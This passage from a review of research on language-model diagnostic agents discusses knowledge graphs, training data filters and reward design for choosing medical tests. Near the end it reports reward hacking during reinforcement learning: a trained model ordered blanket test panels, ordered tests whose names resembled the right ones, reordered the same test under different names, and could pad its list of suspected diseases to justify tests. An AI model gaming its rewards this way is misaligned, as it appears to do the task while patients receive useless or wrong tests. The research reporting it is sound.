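A very cheap blood test has a divisor of 2. A CT angiogram with a cost of 4 and an invasiveness of 1.5, because of the injected dye, has a divisor of 7, so it needs 3.5 times the blood test's value to rank equally. Adding up the values of a test's findings could also favor large panels, because a test that reveals many findings can outrank a more targeted one even if none of those findings separates the diseases.

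The program considers only tests attached to findings of the leading diseases, which should exclude a thyroid test for the man with chest pain. But it only passes its rankings to a language model, which decides whether to ask a question, order a test or make a diagnosis. The prompt describes the graph's suggestions as "HINTS, not truth" and instructs the model not to follow them blindly, so the model can still order the thyroid test. Tan and colleagues don't report how often the model departed from the suggestions.

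The model's leading diagnoses may also differ from the diseases the graph ranks highest. When Tan and colleagues rescored the consultations that used Llama-3.3, the graph ranked the correct disease first about 60% of the time, but the whole system succeeded in 88% of cases. Llama-3.3 must often have chosen a diagnosis other than the one the graph ranked first. A test could then have a clear path from the graph's differential but no connection to the model's.

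### GraphDx's results

Tan and colleagues compared GraphDx with a plain prompt and with MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of doctors. They used 200 cases based on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and 200 based on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. A language model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a success.

| Cases and model | Success: plain prompt | Success: MAI-DxO | Success: GraphDx | Cost: plain prompt | Cost: MAI-DxO | Cost: GraphDx |
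|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 75.0% | 88.7% | $1,063 | $2,460 | $537 |
| MedQA, Kimi-k2 | 66.8% | 64.0% | 93.2% | $1,457 | $2,221 | $1,156 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.3 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 88.3% | $1,857 | $3,029 | $1,066 |
| MIMIC-IV, DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8% | 45.0% | 83.0% | $737 | $1,497 | $341 |
| MIMIC-IV, Kimi-k2 | 54.2% | 45.0% | 79.3% | $1,041 | $957 | $658 |
| MIMIC-IV, Llama-3.3 | 50.3% | 30.8% | 82.2% | $1,164 | $1,820 | $712 |

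GraphDx had the highest success rate and the lowest cost in every row. In one example, a premature baby had pale skin and sometimes stopped breathing during sleep. The plain agent ordered a $2,500 sleep study and missed the cause. GraphDx linked the pale skin to anemia, ordered a $50 blood count and got the diagnosis right. The sleep study was grounded in the baby's breathing problem, but it was a poor first choice.

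The costs are approximate, because Llama-3.3 estimated the price of each test and its estimates differed from those of medical experts by $226 on average. Also, the agent with the plain prompt was asked to be efficient, with no mention of cost, while the GraphDx agent was told that the graph held information about cost. A reminder that tests cost money might therefore explain part of the savings, as it might for MAI-DxO's savings over o3.

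A language model also invented results for tests missing from a case, under instructions to make them fit the patient's condition. All three methods used this simulator, so it didn't directly favor GraphDx. But with it, an agent could get a helpful result from almost any relevant test, which isn't true of real records.

Tan and colleagues don't say where the graph's list of diseases came from, which is the most important missing detail. If they took it from the test cases, the graph would have given the agent a short list of possible answers. They did run a separate test on MIMIC-IV cases whose correct disease was not in the graph. In that test, GraphDx with DeepSeek-V3 averaged 7.65 out of 10, compared with 6.66 for the plain prompt, and cut the cost from $743 to $575.

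So the graph can help even when it doesn't contain the right disease, perhaps because its links between findings and tests are still useful. But it helped less in that case. The same model gained 1.0 points and saved 23%, compared with 1.7 points and 54% on the full MIMIC-IV set. The two sets contain different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of GraphDx's advantage depends on the right disease being in the graph.

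To find out which parts of the system mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Llama-3.3 on the MedQA cases:

| Version | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.7% | $1,857 |
| Graph summary made up by the model | 71.5% | $1,710 |
| Real graph, no scoring or ranking | 77.5% | $1,286 |
| Full GraphDx | 88.3% | $1,066 |

Even a made-up summary helped somewhat. Adding disease scores and test rankings raised success by another 10.8 points over the real graph alone, but Tan and colleagues removed the two together, so the gain could come from better diagnosis, better test choice or both.

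### Links without probabilities

GraphDx at least records how typical each finding is. Many medical graphs record only that a disease and a symptom are connected, which makes it hard to calculate how informative a question would be.

*MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses PrimeKG, a public graph of diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes, to guide a diagnostic agent's questions. The language model proposes a differential, and a program finds those diseases in the graph and collects their symptoms. The program estimates a starting probability for each disease from how close the disease's name is in meaning to the patient's symptoms, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and picks the symptoms to ask about that have the highest expected information gain. If the differential stops changing, the agent has to look for evidence against its current diagnosis before it can finish. The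 part of the graph used has no tests, so the graph doesn't guide which tests the agent orders.

The program also needs the frequency of each symptom in each disease. The graph doesn't include these frequencies, so Wang and colleagues set each one to 1 divided by the number of symptoms linked to the disease. Suppose the graph lists 20 symptoms for embolism and 4 for a strained muscle, and chest pain is among both. The program would use a chest pain frequency of 5% for embolism and 25% for a strained muscle. A report of chest pain would then favor the strained muscle by five to one, only because the graph lists fewer symptoms for it.

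Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can lead to poor questions. The system still reached 69.8% accuracy with Qwen3-8B on cases based on MedQA, compared with 59.4% for AgentClinic's ordinary prompting, and it asked fewer questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 53.8%, compared with 52.8% for the next best method. The percentages are consistent with a set of 106 cases, in which the difference between 53.8% and 52.8% would be one case.

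Removing the graph lowered accuracy with Qwen3-8B to 44.3%. This drop exaggerates the graph's value, because ordinary prompting, which also had no graph, did much better. Accuracy was even lower, at 31.1%, when the system kept the graph but picked symptoms at random. Every random question concerned a symptom that the graph linked to a suspected disease, so a link alone is not enough reason to ask about a symptom. The same is probably true of ordering a test.

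### Letting the graph decide

A graph can guarantee that every order has a path only if the language model can't override it. The closest example is *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which deals with what to do after a scan. A language model converts a written guideline into a graph of questions and decisions. For each patient, another model answers one question at a time from the scan findings, and an ordinary program follows the matching branch until it reaches a category or a care recommendation.

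A similar graph could choose tests for the man with chest pain. The model might have to judge whether his probability of an embolism is below 50%. If it judged that it was, the program would order a D-dimer, and it would order the CT angiogram only if the result was high. The model could not add a thyroid test because no branch would lead to one. It could still misjudge the probability and send the program down the wrong branch, but a doctor could see where the mistake occurred.

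Such a graph would also block every useful test that its designers forgot. A graph made only of diseases, findings and tests might have no path to the creatinine test that should come before the scan. The designers would have to add separate links for safety checks and for tests that help plan treatment.

### Facts the model already knows

Most strong language models can already link a D-dimer to blood clots, so a graph of medical facts may not add anything. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* with four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. Giving the models facts from the PrimeKG graph changed their accuracy on MedQA questions by at most 3.4 percentage points in either direction, which is within the margin of error. This held even when an agent wrote its own searches of the graph, 82% of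 which returned results.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then made up drugs and diseases that no model could have seen in training. On four-option questions about them, the models scored 21% to 23% without the graph, about what guessing would achieve, and 99% to 100% with it. In a mixed set, the graph raised scores by 68 to 78 percentage points on invented facts but didn't raise them on familiar ones, where the models already scored 100%. The two researchers work on the graph software they tested, but their finding that it didn't help with ordinary medical questions does not favor it.

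The models had less trouble with real new facts than with invented ones. Without the graph, they correctly answered about 84% of questions on 13 drugs approved in 2026, most of them too recent to be in the models' training data. They did this mainly by working out a drug's use from its name.

These multiple-choice questions didn't require the models to order tests. A model can correctly explain what a D-dimer is for and still order one by default, so a graph could improve its choices without giving it new knowledge. GraphDx fits this explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the graph from its own knowledge and still did much better with it. The improvement must have come from organizing that knowledge, from the scoring, or from the choice of diseases on the list.

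If Mandarapu and Kunkunuru are right, the most useful facts to put in a graph are local, such as which tests a hospital offers, what they cost and how long they take. A bigger medical graph could even work less well, since *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) concludes that precise graphs matched to the task work better than broad combinations of graphs.

### Missing diseases and wrong links

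A small graph leaves out more diseases. Won and colleagues' graph covered about 74% of the emergency patients who had a diagnosable disease, and their main results include only those patients. For the other 26%, the original system never named the right disease.

Won and colleagues note that the original graph excludes some rare diseases, which are also the ones a doctor is most likely to need help with. They tried two remedies. Adding an "Other" option let the system flag a disease outside the graph, but the share of diseases in the graph that it named first fell from 25.0% to 12.2%. Adding 190 more diseases to the graph lowered that share less, to 20.0%, but in cases of a newly added disease, the expanded system included it among its top four diagnoses only 19.4% of the time.

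Large graphs have gaps too. The version of PrimeKG that Wang and colleagues used has 17,080 diseases but only 11,072 links between diseases and symptoms. Even if every link belonged to a different disease, about a third of the diseases would have no symptoms for the program to ask about.

A graph written by a language model also contains that model's mistakes. Medical professionals checked 243 of GraphDx's links between diseases and findings and judged 8.2% of them wrong and another 15.2% plausible but vague. The average disease has 15.7 findings, so it would have one or two wrong links. Tan and colleagues report no similar check of the links between findings and tests, the ones that justify an order. Zhang and colleagues had two physicians review 200 links from diseases to recommended examinations, and the physicians changed only three.

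A wrong link can do more harm than an occasional mistake by a language model, because the program will use it for every patient whose list includes that disease. If GraphDx wrongly linked a thyroid test to embolism, the order would look well founded because a path in the graph would support it. When DeepSeek-V3 is also the agent, it may not catch the error, since the graph repeats the model's own associations.

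A hospital could use the graph to check orders instead of choosing them. The agent could order any test, and a program would flag those that the graph doesn't link directly to a diagnosis in the agent's differential. A doctor would then see the thyroid test and either cancel it or find out why the agent ordered it. The program would also flag some sensible orders, such as a test for a rare disease missing from the graph, but the patient could still have the test.

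## Training models to link orders to hypotheses

A program that checks orders against a graph can flag a thyroid test only after the agent has proposed it. Training is meant to change what the agent proposes, and even fairly recent models have room to improve. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could diagnose from the complete record. When the model had to request the evidence itself, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. Ling then showed the model the whole case, without the diagnosis, and had it pick the most useful findings. A fresh run that read only the top three findings was right in 73.5% of cases.

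The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model looking back can pick the tests that turned out to be abnormal. GPT-5.5 also wasted many requests, and a quarter of them repeated a finding it already had. But it was still much better at recognizing useful evidence than at asking for it. When Ling matched the number of findings in each case, the gap was still about 30 percentage points, and a menu of possible requests didn't help.

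### From case reports to training examples

MedAction trains a model on examples of ordering tests. Hsu and colleagues turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated cases, which average between five and six documented tests each. Two stronger teacher models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, worked through the cases, writing a differential diagnosis before each round of orders.

The teachers started each case from the beginning three times, then restarted it partway through. For the man with chest pain, two branches might share a normal troponin result, then continue with a D-dimer in one and a chest X-ray in the other. The training data therefore includes more than one reasonable next step from the same evidence. Branching improved the results whether one teacher or both supplied the workups. The final training set has 32,681 examples.

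The teachers encountered setbacks that the ideal workups copied from case reports left out. In an ideal workup, the next test always succeeds because whoever reconstructed it already knew the answer. The model can learn the format of these workups without ever having to recover from a poor choice.

Models trained on the fixed format were also slightly less likely to correct themselves or explore other possibilities. Adding 10% free-form workups to the training data, in which the teacher reasoned without set headings, improved diagnosis and especially the overlap with the documented tests. Requiring a differential and a reason on every turn may therefore narrow the range of tests a model considers.

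### How the filters cut a workup

Some of the teachers' workups were poor, so Hsu and colleagues filtered them with two measures based on knowledge graphs. Disease Trajectory Consistency, or DTC, is the number of links between the agent's leading diagnosis on a given turn and the correct diagnosis in PrimeKG:

DTC(*t*) = h(leading diagnosis on turn *t*, correct diagnosis)

Suppose the man does have a pulmonary embolism, and a teacher's workup goes like this (the distances are invented):

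| Turn | Leading diagnosis | DTC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart attack | 3 |
| 2 | Pericarditis | 4 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | 2 |
| 4 | Strained muscle | 5 |

The filter works backward from the last turn until it finds one with a DTC no higher than on turn 1. Here that is turn 3, so the filter cuts turn 4 and keeps the rest. If every later turn had been farther from the truth than the first, the filter would have discarded the whole workup. A simpler filter that kept only workups with the right final diagnosis would have discarded all four turns.

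The standard depends on the teacher's first guess. If that guess had been a disease six links from embolism, all four turns would have passed. DTC is also based only on the top entry in the differential, so embolism could rise from tenth place to second without affecting DTC.

The other filter uses RAC, the average distance from each diagnosis that entered or left the differential to the nearest test from the previous turn. If a turn's RAC is above 3, the filter removes the preceding turn, on the assumption that its tests were ineffective. Raising the cut-off to 4 kept 78% of the data instead of 53%, but lowered the trained model's performance on MedR-Bench by 3.5%.

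This rule can remove the wrong turn. A sensible order followed by a bad update also gives a high RAC, so the filter may delete the turn with the order and keep the one with the update. The rule also favors large panels, because extra tests can only lower RAC.

Filtering workups with DTC and RAC still improved both diagnosis and test overlap compared with keeping only correct workups, at every training set size from about 1,000 to 32,000 examples. The resulting model also passed the RAC check most often, but this is weak evidence of better grounding because its training examples were selected with the same check.

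### The trained 8B model

Hsu and colleagues trained II-Medical-8B to imitate the filtered workups. Its scores changed as follows:

| | MedR-Bench, before | MedR-Bench, after | Rare diseases, before | Rare diseases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

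The small model became more accurate than Baichuan-M3, a teacher almost 30 times its size, though GPT-5.4 remained well ahead of both.

The MedR-Bench scores suggest that the model simply began to order more tests, though Hsu and colleagues interpret the improvement as a substantial reduction in ungrounded ordering. In a case with ten documented tests, the model would now order about 11 tests instead of 6, and the number outside the documented workup would double to about 5. The results on rare diseases are more encouraging because precision rose along with recall.

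The best evidence of better ordering comes from a clinician who rated 300 workups of 100 rare-disease cases without knowing which model had produced them:

| | Before training | OpenAI o3-mini | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate tests | 39.9% | 48.3% | 66.5% |
| Redundant tests | 49.1% | 35.8% | 18.4% |
| Safe tests | 89.6% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| Workups in a good sequence | 22% | 36% | 49% |

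Unlike an overlap score, these ratings can give credit for a sensible test that the original doctors didn't do. But only one clinician rated the workups, so we don't know whether others would agree. GPT-4o agreed with the clinician 91% of the time, but Hsu and colleagues report its scores only for the final diagnosis, so that agreement is little help in judging the test ratings. The fall in redundant tests may also have little to do with grounding, because a model can learn to stop repeating itself without linking its orders more closely to its differential.

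### Rewarding the right tests

Hsu and colleagues later extended this work with reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, to imitate the filtered workups. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model worked through each case eight times, and training made the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt earned 1 point for the right diagnosis and up to 0.4 for its tests, with small adjustments for repeated orders and correct formatting.

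The obvious way to score the tests is by their overlap with the documented workup, dividing the number of documented tests the agent ordered by the number of tests on either list. Because the documented workup is an imperfect answer key, Hsu and colleagues added a condition based on DTC:

test reward = documented tests ordered that did not push the leading diagnosis farther from the truth ÷ all tests that were ordered, documented or both

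Suppose the man's documented tests are an electrocardiogram, a troponin, a D-dimer, a creatinine and a CT scan, and the agent orders the troponin, the D-dimer and a thyroid test. The two lists contain six different tests and share two of them, so the simple overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Now suppose the troponin comes back normal and the agent switches its leading diagnosis from a heart attack to a strained muscle, which is farther from embolism in the graph. The troponin was a sensible order, but it loses its credit because of what the agent concluded from the result, and the reward falls to 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17.

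The untrained model had an accuracy of 0.46 on MedR-Bench and 0.45 on the rare diseases. Training with different test rewards gave these results:

| Test reward | MedR-Bench | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None (diagnosis only) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Simple overlap | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Overlap with the DTC condition | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Having some reward for tests clearly helped, but the DTC condition made little difference to accuracy. The two-point gain on MedR-Bench is no larger than the typical variation between runs.

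The condition had a bigger effect on how the leading diagnosis changed. The diagnosis moved away from the truth after 15.2% of orders with simple overlap, compared with 4.6% with the condition. The share of orders followed by a move towards the truth hardly changed (34.7% and 35.1%), while the share that left the distance unchanged rose from about 50% to 60%. The agent could therefore have made fewer bad changes partly by holding on to its leading diagnosis.

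Leaving the diagnosis unchanged is sometimes correct, for example when a scan confirms what the agent already suspected. But Hsu and colleagues consider the large share of unchanged diagnoses a sign that the agent still struggles to interpret results.

Larger models gained more from the reward. After imitation training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 6 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter one. MedGemma-27B, which had extra medical training, started higher at 0.65 but finished at 0.74, below the larger Qwen model's 0.77.

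### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends on what happens after an order, not on the agent's reason for it. It also has the main weakness of overlap scores, because it can credit a documented test that the agent had no reason to order but can't credit a sensible test that is undocumented.

The 0.4 limit weakens the penalty for unnecessary tests. An agent that had earned credit for all five documented tests could add two irrelevant ones and still score 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, so its test reward would stay at 0.4.

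The new agent also no longer writes a differential, which makes ungrounded ordering harder to check for, even though the method grew out of the study of that problem. On each turn the agent gives one current diagnosis, brief reasoning and at most one order. If it names a heart attack and orders a D-dimer, an assessor has to find the suspicion of a clot in the reasoning, because there is no list of other suspected diseases.

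Hsu and colleagues had to correct several unwanted behaviors that the reward encouraged. Without entropy regularization, a small bonus for varied choices, the model tended to order the same common panels whatever the patient's complaint. Common tests appear in many documented workups, so ordering them for everyone probably raises the average reward. Training can evidently produce the kind of fixed battery of tests that Wu and colleagues saw in chest pain.

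The model also exploited partial credit. Hsu and colleagues used a text-similarity model to reward tests and diagnoses that resembled the right ones. The trained model learned to order tests that were similar in meaning but had a different diagnostic use, and to settle on wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. In other runs, it ordered the same test again under different names, so the researchers added a penalty for repeats.

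Training can directly reward a model for ordering tests that fit its differential. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a larger language model judges whether the proposed tests are consistent with the diseases the agent has listed. A separate reward encourages the agent to put the correct disease first. Under the consistency reward, a thyroid test for the man with chest pain should lose credit even if his doctors ran one. The agent could justify the test by adding an overactive thyroid to the bottom of its list, though the system also penalizes gaming the reward. *CAREAgent* similarly rewards sound reasoning alongside correct answers and formatting. Both approaches can still reward a convincing reason that did not influence the choice.

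### Rewarding information

Training can also reward a question for how much uncertainty its answer removes. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tried this with MedGemma-4B on synthetic patients. In their diagnostic task, the patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the agent can ask about any of 18 findings before choosing what to do. The agent loses 0.03 points for each question. The researchers set every probability, so they could calculate the best possible strategy, which averages 3.9 questions.

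When the reward depended only on the final decision and the cost of the questions, the agent's average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but it asked fewer questions (1.8, down from 2.5). It had learned to save money by deciding early. Murphy and Saenz then added a credit for information during training:

credit = λ × (entropy before the answer − entropy after it)

Here λ sets how much the information is worth. With this credit, the score rose to 0.313, even though the final evaluation didn't include it. The agent still asked only 2.1 questions on average.

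For the man with chest pain, a D-dimer would receive a small positive credit on average, but a positive result would give it negative credit because that result raises the entropy. The agent has to train on many similar patients before it can learn that the test is worth ordering.

The right value of λ is also hard to find. In a task about choosing a dose of blood thinner, where the best strategy asks about 2.8 questions, the agent's behavior varied widely:

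| λ | Average questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 |

Even at 0.1, where the number of questions was about right, the agent's overall score was slightly lower than before training.

In a third task, on medication refills, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model to imitate good questioning, then rewarded it only for its final decision. Its average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431 as it cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3. The higher average hid a drop for high-risk patients, from 0.195 to 0.032. Only seven of the test patients were high-risk, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

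This reward uses entropy calculated from the simulator's true probabilities, which no hospital has, rather than from the agent's own differential. It therefore trains the agent to ask informative questions, whether or not they follow from that differential.

### A simulator that answers every order

MedAction can't return a result for a test the original doctors didn't do. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* with DiagGym, a language model trained on 114,239 hospital records to generate a plausible result for any test. They used DiagGym to train DiagAgent, which earns 1 point for the right diagnosis, up to 0.5 for test overlap and 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns.

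Their experiments separate the effect of each reward. For a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training | Average turns | Test F1 | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.10 | 16.9% |
| Imitation of all training cases | 8.0 | 0.40 | 45.3% |
| Imitation of 1,000 cases | 8.4 | 0.35 | 36.1% |
| The same, then reward for diagnosis | 4.5 | 0.33 | 60.4% |
| The same, then reward for diagnosis and tests | 5.5 | 0.44 | 61.5% |

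The reward for diagnosis raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, but the overlap between the model's tests and doctors' tests fell slightly. Adding the reward for tests increased the overlap considerably but raised accuracy by only one more point. A model can therefore become much better at diagnosis without choosing tests more like a doctor, so higher accuracy isn't evidence of better grounding.

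The simulator has access to the final diagnosis when it generates a result. Three physicians reviewed 100 of its cases, and a majority judged 95 of them medically consistent, but consistent results can still reveal the diagnosis. If results for an irrelevant test contain hints about the disease, the agent may learn to order that test. The main evaluation used the same simulator, so it would not detect this habit.

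The examples that the model imitates have a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 had the full hospital record, including the final diagnosis, when it wrote the preliminary diagnoses and the reason for each test. It also left out routine tests and kept those most relevant to that diagnosis. A model that imitates these examples learns to copy reasons that another model wrote after the diagnosis was known.

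*MedExAgent* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to question patients, order examinations and make diagnoses when the information is noisy. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) has an environment with 42 diagnostic tests, 21 physical examinations and eight specialist departments, where a typical case takes 20 to 30 decisions. It keeps workups as training examples if they reach the right diagnosis and follow valid procedures. A workup could pass both checks and still include orders that have no link to the agent's differential.

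### Learning which test would have helped

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, train on real hospital records without needing examples of good workups. Their system has two parts, both based on Llama 3 8B. One learns to diagnose from complete records and then stays fixed. The other, the planner, learns to choose tests that would have helped the first part reach the right diagnosis:

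gain from a test = log(probability of the correct disease after the result) − log(probability before it)

If the man has a clot, a positive CT scan raises its probability from 20% to 82%, a gain of 1.41 in its natural logarithm. A positive D-dimer raises it to 28%, a gain of 0.35, and a thyroid test leaves it unchanged, a gain of zero. The method converts these gains into target probabilities for the planner. With Shen and colleagues' settings, the targets would be 63% for the scan, 22% for the D-dimer and 15% for the thyroid test. Even a useless test gets a substantial share because the conversion never reduces an option to zero.

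The gain depends on the test result and the correct diagnosis, which aren't available to the planner when it chooses a test. Over many patients, though, the planner can learn which tests usually help people with a similar history. If the probabilities are accurate, the average gain equals the expected information gain, so the planner learns from experience what ACTMED estimates for each patient.

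Shen and colleagues tested the system on the abdominal records that Hager and colleagues had used, which cover four diseases:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReAct, a prompted agent | 74.9% |
| LA-CDM, a trained agent | 81.3% |
| Random choice of tests | 84.8% |
| Shen and colleagues' planner | 93.4% |
| All results at once | 94.2% |

The planner did almost as well as a model given every result, and it often stopped after a single step. But random choice also did well, because there are only three options: a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging. An agent that chooses "laboratory tests" receives all the patient's laboratory results, so it never has to decide between a D-dimer and a thyroid test. Several larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored over 95% in the same setup without any training for the task.

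The planner's prompt contains the patient's history and results but no differential, so its choices may suit the patient but can't follow from a written list of suspected diseases. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces LA-CDM, which is closer to the diagnostic cycle doctors use. One agent states a hypothesis and its confidence in it, then passes both to a second agent, which chooses the next test. Researchers could edit the hypothesis before the second agent receives it and see whether that agent orders a different test. LA-CDM scored lower, so a system built around hypotheses won't necessarily diagnose better.

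### Lessons stored as text

An agent can also learn from past cases without changes to its weights. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DxEvolve, an agent that writes a short lesson after each practice case. The lesson describes the pattern of symptoms, the tests worth ordering and how to interpret them. When a similar patient arrives, the agent can look up a few relevant lessons and is instructed to ignore any that don't fit the evidence.

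On 400 of the same abdominal cases, DxEvolve was on average 11.2% more accurate than Hager and colleagues' original method across several language models. It was 9.1% more accurate than a version without the lessons. In a separate set of 80 cases, its accuracy reached 90.4% with the strongest models, compared with 88.8% for doctors, who had seen the complete records while DxEvolve had to request its evidence.

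Ren and colleagues then tried the lessons from the Boston records on 293 patients at a hospital in China. For diseases that the lessons covered, DxEvolve was 10.2% more accurate than the original method, and the lessons accounted for about half of this gain. For two diseases that the lessons didn't cover, liver abscess and urinary tract infection, the gain was 17.1%, of which the lessons contributed 4.5%. The lessons were still useful at the new hospital, but less so than at the one they came from.

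Most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 practice cases, which raised accuracy by about 9%. The next 1,000 added only 0.9%. Lessons from cases the agent had misdiagnosed were especially common when DxEvolve corrected an error. This suggests that misdiagnosed cases provide better lessons, although difficult patients may simply resemble the ones the agent got wrong before.

DxEvolve's workups also matched the documented ones more closely than the original method's did, with an average agreement of 0.89 compared with 0.68. The score combines agreement on physical examinations, laboratory tests, imaging and the order in which the agent requested them. Ren and colleagues didn't report this score for DxEvolve without its lessons, so the improvement could come from the rest of the system.

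A lesson can link a pattern of symptoms directly to a test, bypassing the differential. If a lesson recommended a D-dimer for sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the agent might order one without listing pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis. But a doctor could read the lesson and correct or delete it. Researchers could also delete it and rerun the same case to see whether the agent still orders the D-dimer, which is much harder to do with a habit stored in a model's weights.
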